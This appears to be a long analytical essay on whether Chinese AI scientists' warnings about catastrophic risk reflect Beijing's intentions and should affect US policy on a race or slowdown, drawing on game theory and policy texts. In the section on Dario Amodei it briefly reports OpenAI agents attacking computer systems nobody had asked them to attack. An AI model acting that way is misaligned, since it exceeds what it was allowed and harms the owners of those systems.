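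Leaving out the IDAIS statements weakens the memo in places. MIRI writes that Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan have all expressed concern about "the deadly potential of superhuman AI", but it quotes Xue only complaining, on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, that international agreements on AI are fragmented. Xue signed the Beijing statement, whose warning would have supported the claim directly. MIRI also leaves out the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed. That call is closer to what MIRI wants than any other text with Chinese signers.

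The choice still makes sense for an audience of policymakers. A senator wants to know what Xi's government will do, and a vice premier's speech is more direct evidence of that than a professor's signature. Nobody can object that Western organizers helped draft the speech, either. But MIRI gives up precision. The Beijing signers named abilities that no system should have, while the officials in the memo ask for frameworks, consensus and "robust rules", and none of them names a level of capability at which development should stop. The clearest limit in the memo is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which rules out one use of AI but doesn't limit how capable either country's systems can become.

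MIRI tries to connect the scientists to the state by pointing out that Yao, Zeng and Xue help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called its creation a "significant victory" for people in China who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but treated its influence at home as an open question.

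MIRI moves from the modest conclusion to the ambitious one in the memo's first two sentences. It begins with China's "willingness to engage on global AI governance" and then presents the quotations as proof of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". A government can engage by attending meetings without conceding anything, but to coordinate it must change what it does, and most of the quotations don't go that far. MIRI does not say that China would accept a halt.

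MIRI's revisions made its memo more cautious. In April it quoted The Economist's inference from a 2024 Party document that Xi "takes the doomers' concerns seriously", but it had dropped the passage by July. The July version introduced Xi's Shanghai speech as a warning "that AI could escape human control". The October version gives Xi's words without that interpretation, which is fairer because the meaning of "loss of control" in the speech is disputed. But MIRI still included only quotations that help its case. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that in September China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering". MIRI updated the memo a few weeks later without mentioning the ministry's response.

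### Nathan Labenz's report from China

Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and devoted the second of three podcast episodes to the "but China" objection. He hoped listeners would share it with people who believe China does not care about AI safety. On The Cognitive Revolution he cites none of the joint statements. The only Chinese AI scientist he names is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who did not sign the Shanghai statement. In 2024 Zhou proposed the "45-degree line", the idea that capability and safety should rise equally when plotted against each other. Labenz found this idea widely accepted in China but found that Chinese models fall short of it.

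His main evidence is Chinese researchers' work on AI safety. He attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers credited American and British groups such as METR and Apollo Research as inspiration. Concordia AI's database shows Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rising from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. This research shows more commitment than signing a statement, because it takes years that the same people could have spent making models more capable. But it does not show how worried they are about extinction. One professor who had published widely on AI safety seemed surprised to hear that Americans compare their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch.

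Executives at one large technology company told Labenz emphatically that they cared about catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear weapons. He does not name the people he met, so nobody can check these accounts, and the executives had reason to impress a visiting American. Someone also told him that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western psychological operation to slow China down, though he met nobody who seemed to believe it. That suspicion resembles the American one that Chinese warnings are a trick.

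Labenz also cites Xi's Shanghai speech, which he thinks makes Xi sound like a hawk on AI safety next to Vice President Vance. He disputes the claim that China will never slow down, saying that regulators kept Chinese companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while writing the rules. This shows that the government will hold back its own companies when it is worried enough. But Labenz concedes that the worry was not necessarily about existential safety and that the race mattered less then. Regulators who delayed chatbots to control political content might not do the same over a danger they consider remote.

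Labenz says that China does care, but "that doesn't get us all the way through to an international treaty". He argues for an agreement in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, which he released shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. To people who think that America could never make a deal with China, he replies, "Not with that attitude, you won't." He would like America to trade chips, and perhaps some chipmaking know-how, for Chinese expertise in solar energy, batteries and robotics, and the two countries to pace frontier AI together. In the longer run he imagines research computers under joint control and ways for each side to check the other's claims without learning its secrets.

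The evidence from the second episode supports only part of this. The trade in chips would speed up Chinese AI, so Beijing's interest in it would not show whether Beijing would accept limits. Labenz also argues that China's leaders will never again let their country fall behind in technology, because they blame past weakness for a century of foreign domination. Such leaders might accept a limit that bound both countries equally, but they would want strong proof that the Americans were keeping to it. Labenz had warned listeners that he would be more of an "idealist dreamer" in the final episode.

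His interests are mixed. Anthropic, which sponsors the podcast, lobbies to keep advanced chips out of China, the opposite of what he recommends. The podcast's network belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for the website that used the race argument against California's safety bill. He paid for his own flights and hotels but accepted about half a dozen meals from his hosts.

### The Western co-signers and the step to a treaty

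Bengio, Hinton and Russell share responsibility for the joint texts. In Beijing, they and their Chinese colleagues compared preventing an AI catastrophe with the cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. The comparison answers part of the race argument, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each expected the worst of the other. But those treaties relied on satellites that could count missile silos, and in Venice the signers were still asking for money to develop comparable ways of checking AI. Yao and Zhang have also signed a stronger demand, the call to prohibit superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, which is headed by the physicist Max Tegmark.

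Commentators have drawn the political lesson more openly. A September column in the Taipei Times (2024) used the Venice statement by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others to argue that Americans should not treat China "as an excuse". The columnist wanted American regulators to copy China by writing narrow laws against known risks, while working with industry on guardrails for "far-off existential dangers". The modest conclusion is almost enough to support a proposal this mild. If narrow rules slowed development only a little, the United States could adopt them without any promise from Beijing.

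The op-ed *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* cites Yao's view that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. It treats the race as a coordination problem and proposes a conditional treaty, which would limit development only when serious threats such as loss of control came too close. This would make signing easier, since neither country gives up anything at first. But it postpones the hardest question, which is when the danger has arrived, and the two governments would have to agree on the answer just when the leading country had the most to lose by stopping. Yao's warning is a reason to want such a treaty, but it isn't evidence of whether Beijing would sign.

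Some of the Chinese figures whom Westerners cite attach their own conditions. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, presents Chinese scientists' part in international safety discussions as a sign that China is open to dialogue, and asks for AI safety to be discussed at high-level meetings. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed three IDAIS statements, goes further. China-US Focus quotes her as saying that people will find a way to keep AI under control "as long as the U.S. and China can cooperate". The same article says American efforts to block China's technological progress have poisoned the atmosphere. An American who supports export controls will see a condition in this, and may conclude that the warning is partly a bargaining position.

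### Beijing's words in late 2026

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might give AI aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy, but even without the scientists' statements, it is now hard to maintain that nobody near power in China has considered the possibility.

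The Qiushi article did not call for slowing down, and others in China have opposed it. On 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong co-hosted by Tsinghua, Gao Wen rejected appeals from OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier training. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, adding that regulation should make systems trustworthy and not hold the technology back. Gao was making Ding's point about brakes, but as an argument against slowing down.

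However, Gao was answering appeals from American companies, not an offer from Washington. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, take a position between the two conclusions. They think neither country is ready to slow down, but the two still have plenty to talk about.

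## The case that the statements change nothing, or serve Beijing

A reader can accept that Yao and Zeng are sincerely afraid and still think their warnings should not affect American policy. Beijing need not act on its scientists' fears, so it will race if it expects to gain from it. The warnings may also do harm if they persuade Americans to slow down while China carries on. These objections are consistent, because a government that planned to race would want its rival to expect restraint.

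### Racing pays, whatever the scientists fear

The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* is a plain example of the non-reciprocation argument. Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, had called for a moratorium on building data centers, partly because AI might soon be smarter than humans. The writer did not dispute that fear, but replied that any American slowdown "would not be reciprocated and would be costly". Beijing has made AI dominance a national objective and tied civilian AI to its military and intelligence services. The writer also argued that the leading country will set the international rules, so the United States would lose its influence over how others use AI if it fell behind.

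The evidence for this is what China is doing now. Another Washington Examiner op-ed, *Bernie Sanders has launched a war against AI and robotics* (2026), describes China as going "pedal to the metal" to bring AI into its economy. But China would be building quickly today whether it would never accept limits or would accept them only if America did too, so its speed is weak evidence for either possibility. China could also use AI widely in factories while accepting a limit on the most capable systems.

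Jack Butler extends the doubt about scientists' signatures to those of governments. In a Wall Street Journal column that Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reprints, he writes that the Soviet Union often broke its arms agreements and that "only credible American force ensured compliance". If so, even a promise from Xi would be worth little by itself. But Butler's history also implies that agreements with a hostile state can work when they are enforced, which is a reason to demand enforcement rather than refuse a deal.

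*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2023, five months before the Oxford statement, makes the most detailed case against trusting Chinese caution. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then both at the Center for a New American Security, argue that an AI disaster is most likely in China because the Communist Party suppresses news of accidents, so the public cannot demand reform and businesses take safety lightly. They call this "disaster amnesia" and think it helps explain why Chinese people are so optimistic about technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Drexel and Kelley add that a country trying to catch up usually takes more risks than the country it is chasing.

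Their best evidence is the history of two epidemics. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and the disease killed 774 people worldwide. Beijing then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, officials did not acknowledge that it spread between people until 20 January, by which time seven million people had left the city. This objection is stronger than the claim that China's leaders are indifferent, because they had feared a repeat of SARS and paid to prevent one, but local officials still had more to lose by reporting bad news than by hiding it.

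The essay's other examples are less decisive. He Jiankui, the scientist who secretly created the first gene-edited babies in 2018, received praise in China at first, but the authorities imprisoned him after an international outcry. Drexel and Kelley regard this as a clumsy reversal and say that later legislation left loopholes for similar work. The case still shows that Beijing will sometimes punish reckless science when foreigners object. The survey is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because people who think AI does more good than harm may still want protection against the worst harms.

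Drexel and Kelley recommend that American companies improve their safety work and that Washington promote global safety standards, monitor dangerous work in foreign laboratories and restrict the flow of easily weaponized research to China. They do not conclude that America should race without restraint. If China is prone to accidents, Americans have more reason to want it under shared rules, but also more reason to doubt that it would follow them.

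In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, from August 2023, Joe Webster asked both guests about Chinese people who warn of AI's dangers. Drexel mentioned "a handful of signatures" on that year's open letters and said it was unclear how much influence the signers had. Kelley said that Beijing's support for international standards made her wonder, "Is it all for show?" There are far more signatures now, but a longer list of professors does not resolve Drexel's doubt about their influence.

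### When the other side's fear matters: a two-player game

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to restrain AI development or race. The table gives the payoffs to the United States. China's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 5 or 3 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that China restrains. If the United States restrains, it can expect 4q points. If it races, the result depends on what racing alone is worth:

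- If racing alone pays 5, racing yields 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. This is always one point more than restraint, whatever q is.
- If racing alone pays 3, racing yields 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Restraint is better when 4q > 1 + 2q, which means when q is above one half.

If the payoff for racing while the other country holds back is 5, the Chinese statements are irrelevant, because America would do better by racing even if it were certain that China would hold back. Both countries reason this way and end up with 1 point each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff is 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do, so evidence about Chinese intentions can change what America should do.

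Winning the race is worth 5 points if nothing goes wrong, but believing that racing could cause a catastrophe lowers the expected value to 3. Suppose a catastrophe would score −15 and racing alone carried a 10% chance of causing one. The expected payoff would be 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3. In this example, once the chance of catastrophe passes 5%, racing alone is worth less than the 4 points from mutual restraint.

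Chinese racing could also cause a catastrophe, and counting that risk lowers both numbers in the right-hand column. If the risk to America is the same whether or not America restrains, both numbers fall by the same amount and the threshold stays at one half. A greater fear of Chinese dominance raises the threshold. If America's payoff from restraining alone is −2 instead of 0, restraint is better only when q is above three quarters. People who fear both a catastrophe and a Chinese victory can therefore reasonably ask for much stronger evidence before they agree to slow down.

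If China's leaders share the scientists' fear, China's payoff from racing alone is closer to 3 than to 5, which makes Chinese restraint more likely and so raises q. But a higher q matters only to an American who thinks winning the race alone would be dangerous. An American who puts that danger near zero has no reason to care what Chinese scientists fear, unless their arguments change that estimate.

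The warnings may also be too weak to raise the probability that China will show restraint above the threshold. A reader who starts at 25% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to reach 50%. A reader who starts at 5% needs a ratio of 19, and academics' signatures are unlikely to be such strong evidence about a government.

Like fear, a penalty for breaking an agreement can change the payoffs, making racing alone less attractive even to a government that isn't afraid. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is constrained, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. This answers Butler better than any number of signatures would, although the two governments would first have to negotiate the penalty.

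### The claim that the warnings help Beijing slow America down

In the game, China does best when America holds back and China races. A Chinese government that wanted this outcome would have a reason to exaggerate its fear. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the head of the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, accusing Beijing of "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves" because China cannot build as fast. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* made a similar accusation in April 2026, describing Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who were about to join Sanders on a panel in the Capitol, as "CCP-backed academics".

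The fullest version is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), which came out in May. Its author, Sam Lyman, alleges that foreign influence reaches the American movement against data centers by three routes:

- State media: Chinese outlets blamed American data centers for rising electricity bills, and Russia's RT promoted local campaigns to ban them. Meanwhile, China was paying up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers.
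- Neville Roy Singham: this American businessman, who lives in Shanghai, reportedly gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Groups in his network oppose data centers and American controls on chip exports.
- European donors: charities tied to foreign billionaires, chiefly the Swiss Hansjörg Wyss and the British Alan Parker, have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. Some of these groups signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a national moratorium on new data centers.

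The donations from Europe are not evidence of Chinese influence. Lyman links Parker's foundation to China through its grants to make Chinese infrastructure projects abroad greener, but those grants have nothing to do with AI. The state-media articles and Singham's funding are better evidence that people aligned with Beijing oppose American data centers. But Lyman shows only that the three groups favor the same policy, and leaves open whether they coordinate.

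The report does discuss two of the scientists, Zeng and Xue. Lyman calls them "veteran PRC state-media voices" and lists their appearances. Zeng wrote in China Daily in 2022 against "exclusive groups" in AI governance, and Xue told the state broadcaster CGTN in February 2025 that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Xue also advises China's State Council. These are fair reasons not to treat either as independent of the government, and Xue's opposition to export controls is convenient for Beijing.

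But none of the articles or broadcasts that Lyman attributes to them calls for fewer American data centers or a slower American AI industry. Lyman also says the CGTN interview took place less than three months before the Capitol panel, but the gap was 14 months. The report never mentions the IDAIS statements or any other joint warning, and does not name Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin. It therefore gives no evidence that Beijing prompted the warnings or that the signers meant to slow only America.

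Lyman has interests of his own. He was chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who attacked Sanders for inviting the two scientists. Before that, he worked for a company that builds infrastructure for cryptocurrency and AI. Domino Theory criticizes the report for lacking rigorous independent investigation. A June 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office nevertheless cites it, and mentions the "Chinese government affiliates" on the panel in the same passage as the foreign money, although Lyman found no financial link between them.

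Later evidence does show Chinese activity, but only in small operations. In *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, Walker (2026) reports that about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm had tried to turn Americans against AI when opposition was already widespread. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, a WIRED article, reports that OpenAI identified accounts that used ChatGPT to make images attacking data centers, but found no sign that their messages had spread much. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) reviews the main allegations and finds the evidence weak. Masley also cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split on having a data center nearby in August 2025 but opposed it by 71% to 21% the following May, a large change that a few ineffective bot farms do not explain well.

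Events in September 2026 roughly tested the idea that Beijing wants to talk Americans into slowing down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all endorsed a slowdown within days of each other. One might expect a Chinese propaganda outlet with that aim to welcome this. Instead, Qi quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the goal of containing China. Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the executives of trying to protect their market dominance.

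This test is imperfect because Anthropic's Dario Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with a call for tighter controls on chips for China. A suspicious American could also argue that Global Times attacked the appeal on purpose, because its praise would have discredited the appeal in Washington. But neither praise nor an attack is evidence of a plot if both would be taken as proof of it.

The joint statements include proposals that would bind Chinese companies too, such as the London proposal on open-weight models. Someone trying to slow only America would have little reason to include these, which also counts against the theory.

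The warnings could still help Beijing without any plot, whatever the scientists' motives. An American might hear that Chinese scientists are afraid, assume that China will restrain itself, and support a moratorium that binds only the United States. Sanders had introduced a bill for an American moratorium on data centers about a month before he hosted Zeng and Xue, although he also called for cooperation with China. The remedy is to cite the warnings together with the joint limits the scientists asked for.

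### Dario Amodei: slow down, but keep China behind

Amodei accepts much of the scientists' fear and much of the race argument. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

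His plan has three steps, and only the last depends on China. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

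In effect, Amodei wants America to use part of its lead for safety. If it is a year ahead, it can use some of that year for caution and still finish first. This avoids the game's all-or-nothing choice, because America can restrain itself a little without risking the payoff of 0. It also makes the Chinese scientists' warnings less important, because the first two steps make sense even if Beijing does not fear AI.

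Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The last step of his plan was to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This matches the position of his company, Anthropic, which argued in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, but that does not make the argument wrong.

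The two halves of this last step work against each other. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The game shows why fear might not be enough to change that. Suppose China's leaders fear catastrophe, so that racing alone is worth only 3 to them, but mutual restraint on Amodei's terms is worth 2 instead of 4 because it locks in America's lead. Racing is then better for China whether America restrains itself (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0). China would turn down the deal despite its fear, and Americans might wrongly conclude that it had never been afraid.

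Amodei could reply that export controls also reduce what China can gain by racing. If the controls pushed the value of racing alone below 2, restraint could again be China's better choice. Salib's proposal relies on similar pressure, with Washington ready to use "the threat of throttling" to win a mutual deal. This differs from keeping controls in place whatever China does, because a threat encourages restraint only if China can avoid the punishment by agreeing.

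Beijing's early response fits Salib's prediction. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, which differs from a pause on equal terms.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. This gives a reason to doubt that racing alone has a payoff of 5 in the game, even for the winner.

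In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project makes the opposite criticism of the plan. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, America could not slow down for long enough without losing its lead, so Chinese cooperation would be essential. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to reach superintelligence regardless, America would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

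## The view that the scientists are sincere but may not move the state

A joint slowdown of the kind Lifland wants would probably require China's leaders, not only its scientists, to have some fear of AI. Analysts who study Chinese policy documents tend to place those leaders between indifference and alarm. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks, but judged that its leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They think the scientists' concern is sincere but has not yet produced substantive safety policy in China.

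Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A leader who believes this sees being behind America as a danger as well as a missed opportunity. In the earlier calculation, where China holds back only if p × H exceeds G, this belief makes G larger. Xi could accept that Yao is right to worry, act on some of his advice, and still want China to catch up first.

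### How a scientist's worry reaches the leadership

Company executives dominate American debates over AI policy. Chinese business leaders have less desire and ability to shape public debate, according to Sheehan, and academics fill most of the seats on government advisory bodies. Several signers of the joint statements have held such posts. Xue Lan chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi has sat on the same committee. Yao's influence comes more from his prestige. Graduates of the undergraduate program he created at Tsinghua have founded leading AI companies, and in 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but it doesn't show whether he shares Yao's fear of extinction.

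The Party also influences the universities. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents in China are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Scientists who want to be heard therefore have a reason to present their worries in a way that suits those goals. Fu Ying's February 2025 op-ed in the South China Morning Post may be an example. She warned of risks from future AI systems but also defended open-source models, a Chinese strength, arguing that outsiders can find their flaws more easily. Her co-signer Bengio disagrees, and has warned that open-sourcing increasingly powerful models could be catastrophic.

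Gao Wen has had unusually direct access to the leadership, and his advice differs from Yao's. In 2018 he lectured on AI to the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders. Three years later he co-authored a paper about an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps improving itself until it far surpasses humans. The paper warned that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan treats it as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risk. But the paper came after the lecture, so it is not evidence of what Gao told the Politburo. At the 2024 World AI Conference he said artificial general intelligence was a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research toward safety.

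Gao said in Hong Kong in December 2026 that development was "paramount", but according to Faisal he made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives, which he would restrict. That exception is close to the Beijing red line on autonomous improvement, so Gao might support a limit on that ability while opposing a general slowdown. On the same panel, Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, with strict safety rules like those for civil aviation. Xue, the moderator, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. Chinese officials therefore hear conflicting advice from experts who all take the technology's dangers seriously.

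Gao's remarks are not necessarily government policy. Xinhua, the state news agency, left the argument over a slowdown out of its report on the forum (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*) and quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on cooperation and sound governance.

A concern can also appear in one ministry's documents without affecting the law, because several parts of the Chinese state compete to govern AI. Xue's committee advised the science ministry, but the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The regulator required companies to carry out safety evaluations, but mainly to prevent the spread of content that was politically sensitive or violated citizens' economic and social rights.

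### What the phrase "always under human control" can prove

For years Party leaders had said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and China's control over its own technology. In 2021 Xue's committee used wording closer to that of AI safety researchers, and Xi later adopted it.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
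| September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence | The science ministry's expert committee | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi and the foreign ministry | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Party leadership | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
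| April 2025 | Summary of a study session on AI | Politburo | "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" |
| July 2026 | Speech at the World AI Conference | Xi | "always under human control" and "forestall loss of control" |

None of these texts puts a legal duty on AI developers. The repetition shows that by 2023 Xi was willing to use a phrase that a committee of experts had used two years earlier, but not that the committee persuaded him of anything. Officials who draft such texts reuse approved wording, and diplomats had been discussing human control of weapons for years.

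Suppose the phrase had a 90% chance of appearing in Xi's initiative if the committee had influenced him, and a 45% chance if the drafters had just used familiar language. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and a reader who had put the chance of influence at 50% would raise it to 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but the phrase is weak evidence of influence as long as it could easily have appeared anyway.

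Xi's drafters cannot have taken the phrase from the first IDAIS statement, which the Oxford signers published on 31 October 2023. The foreign ministry's text of the initiative, which MIRI cites, is dated 20 October. If the scientists influenced the initiative, they did so through committees, private advice or earlier public warnings.

The Third Plenum decision is better evidence of what the leadership feared, although its clause on AI safety doesn't include the phrase. Party leaders set economic and social policy at this meeting, held about every five years. They called for an AI safety oversight system in a passage on threats to public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan is confident that they did not mean censorship here, because they dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. The meaning of anquan is therefore clearer here than in most official texts.

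It is less clear which large-scale dangers they had in mind. An official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and "norms of international relations". An op-ed in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, came closer to the scientists' concerns by calling for research into the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". But Singer and colleagues identify its writer as a senior official in Jiangsu province, not a national leader.

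The April 2025 session was only the second that the Politburo had devoted to AI. CnAISDA's founders had launched their association two months earlier and called for early warning of catastrophic risks, and Singer and colleagues suggest that they may have influenced the leaders' thinking. The shared language is weak evidence for this, because Party leaders had already asked for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety at the Third Plenum, in the same passage as the clause on AI. They could have taken the vocabulary from their own emergency planning.

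In the official English text of his July 2026 speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and told the conference to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, considers the mention of loss of control the most interesting new element of the speech. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, she writes that "control" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, but that "loss of control" (失控) is probably best understood as AI systems going wrong. Xi had used the term in January about future technologies in general, but this was the first time he is known to have applied it specifically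 to AI.

This reading makes it less likely that Xi meant only the Party's control over society. But Arcesati does not conclude that Xi shares the scientists' fear of superintelligence. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech defined human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power. A government that does not believe machines might kill everyone could still worry about people handing them too many decisions.

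Elsewhere in the speech, Xi praised AI as an engine of growth and promised that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". Like Ding's remark about brakes, this is hard to read as a promise to slow down.

### CnAISDA: a national network with no budget of its own

CnAISDA is the clearest institutional success of the scientists who warn of catastrophe. After Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Several said so on a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, in response to comments by Max Tegmark. For months afterward, different groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the role, and websites went up claiming to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA launched beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Zeng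 and Fu as notable figures in building it.

The network is made up of existing institutions rather than being a new agency. Members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. This arrangement meant the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. It also brought in people whose main concern is growth. One member is an industrial development center under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to balance the safety researchers or just to provide administrative support. "Safety" comes before "development" in the network's English name but after it in the Chinese name.

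The network's legal standing is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful state planning agency, later confirmed this, according to the same three researchers' follow-up article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Neither study could establish the network's exact relationship to the government.

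In 2025 it appeared to have no budget, dedicated staff or research teams of its own. Its address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people.

The researchers found no sign that CnAISDA could test frontier models independently or require a company to change one. Some members did run tests, including for dangerous chemical advice, but the quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge. The founders mainly wanted a body that could speak for China abroad, and even this was difficult. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which bars American organizations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Scientific contact remained legal but became riskier.

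The founders' own proposals were more ambitious. In a text for the Paris launch, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese, the founders called for scientific consensus on red lines. In the English version, they also called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, they called only for early warning about such systems, which is a weaker request because a threshold is a commitment to decide in advance how much danger is too much. In the Oxford statement, the weaker request was in the English version.

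Singer and colleagues suggested judging CnAISDA's influence at home by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the World AI Conference that July, and by whether concrete commitments followed. The results were modest. CnAISDA held well-attended panels, which probably introduced many listeners to ideas such as technical verification, and it reissued a slightly expanded set of voluntary company commitments. Premier Li Qiang announced Chinese support for a new World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purpose is much broader than preventing catastrophe. In AI Frontiers, the researchers called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and found that it had taken "little substantive action" on global-scale risks.

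With CnAISDA, the scientists won official backing for an institution, but the government gave them a role that placed almost no burden on Chinese AI companies.

### How many Chinese experts share the fear

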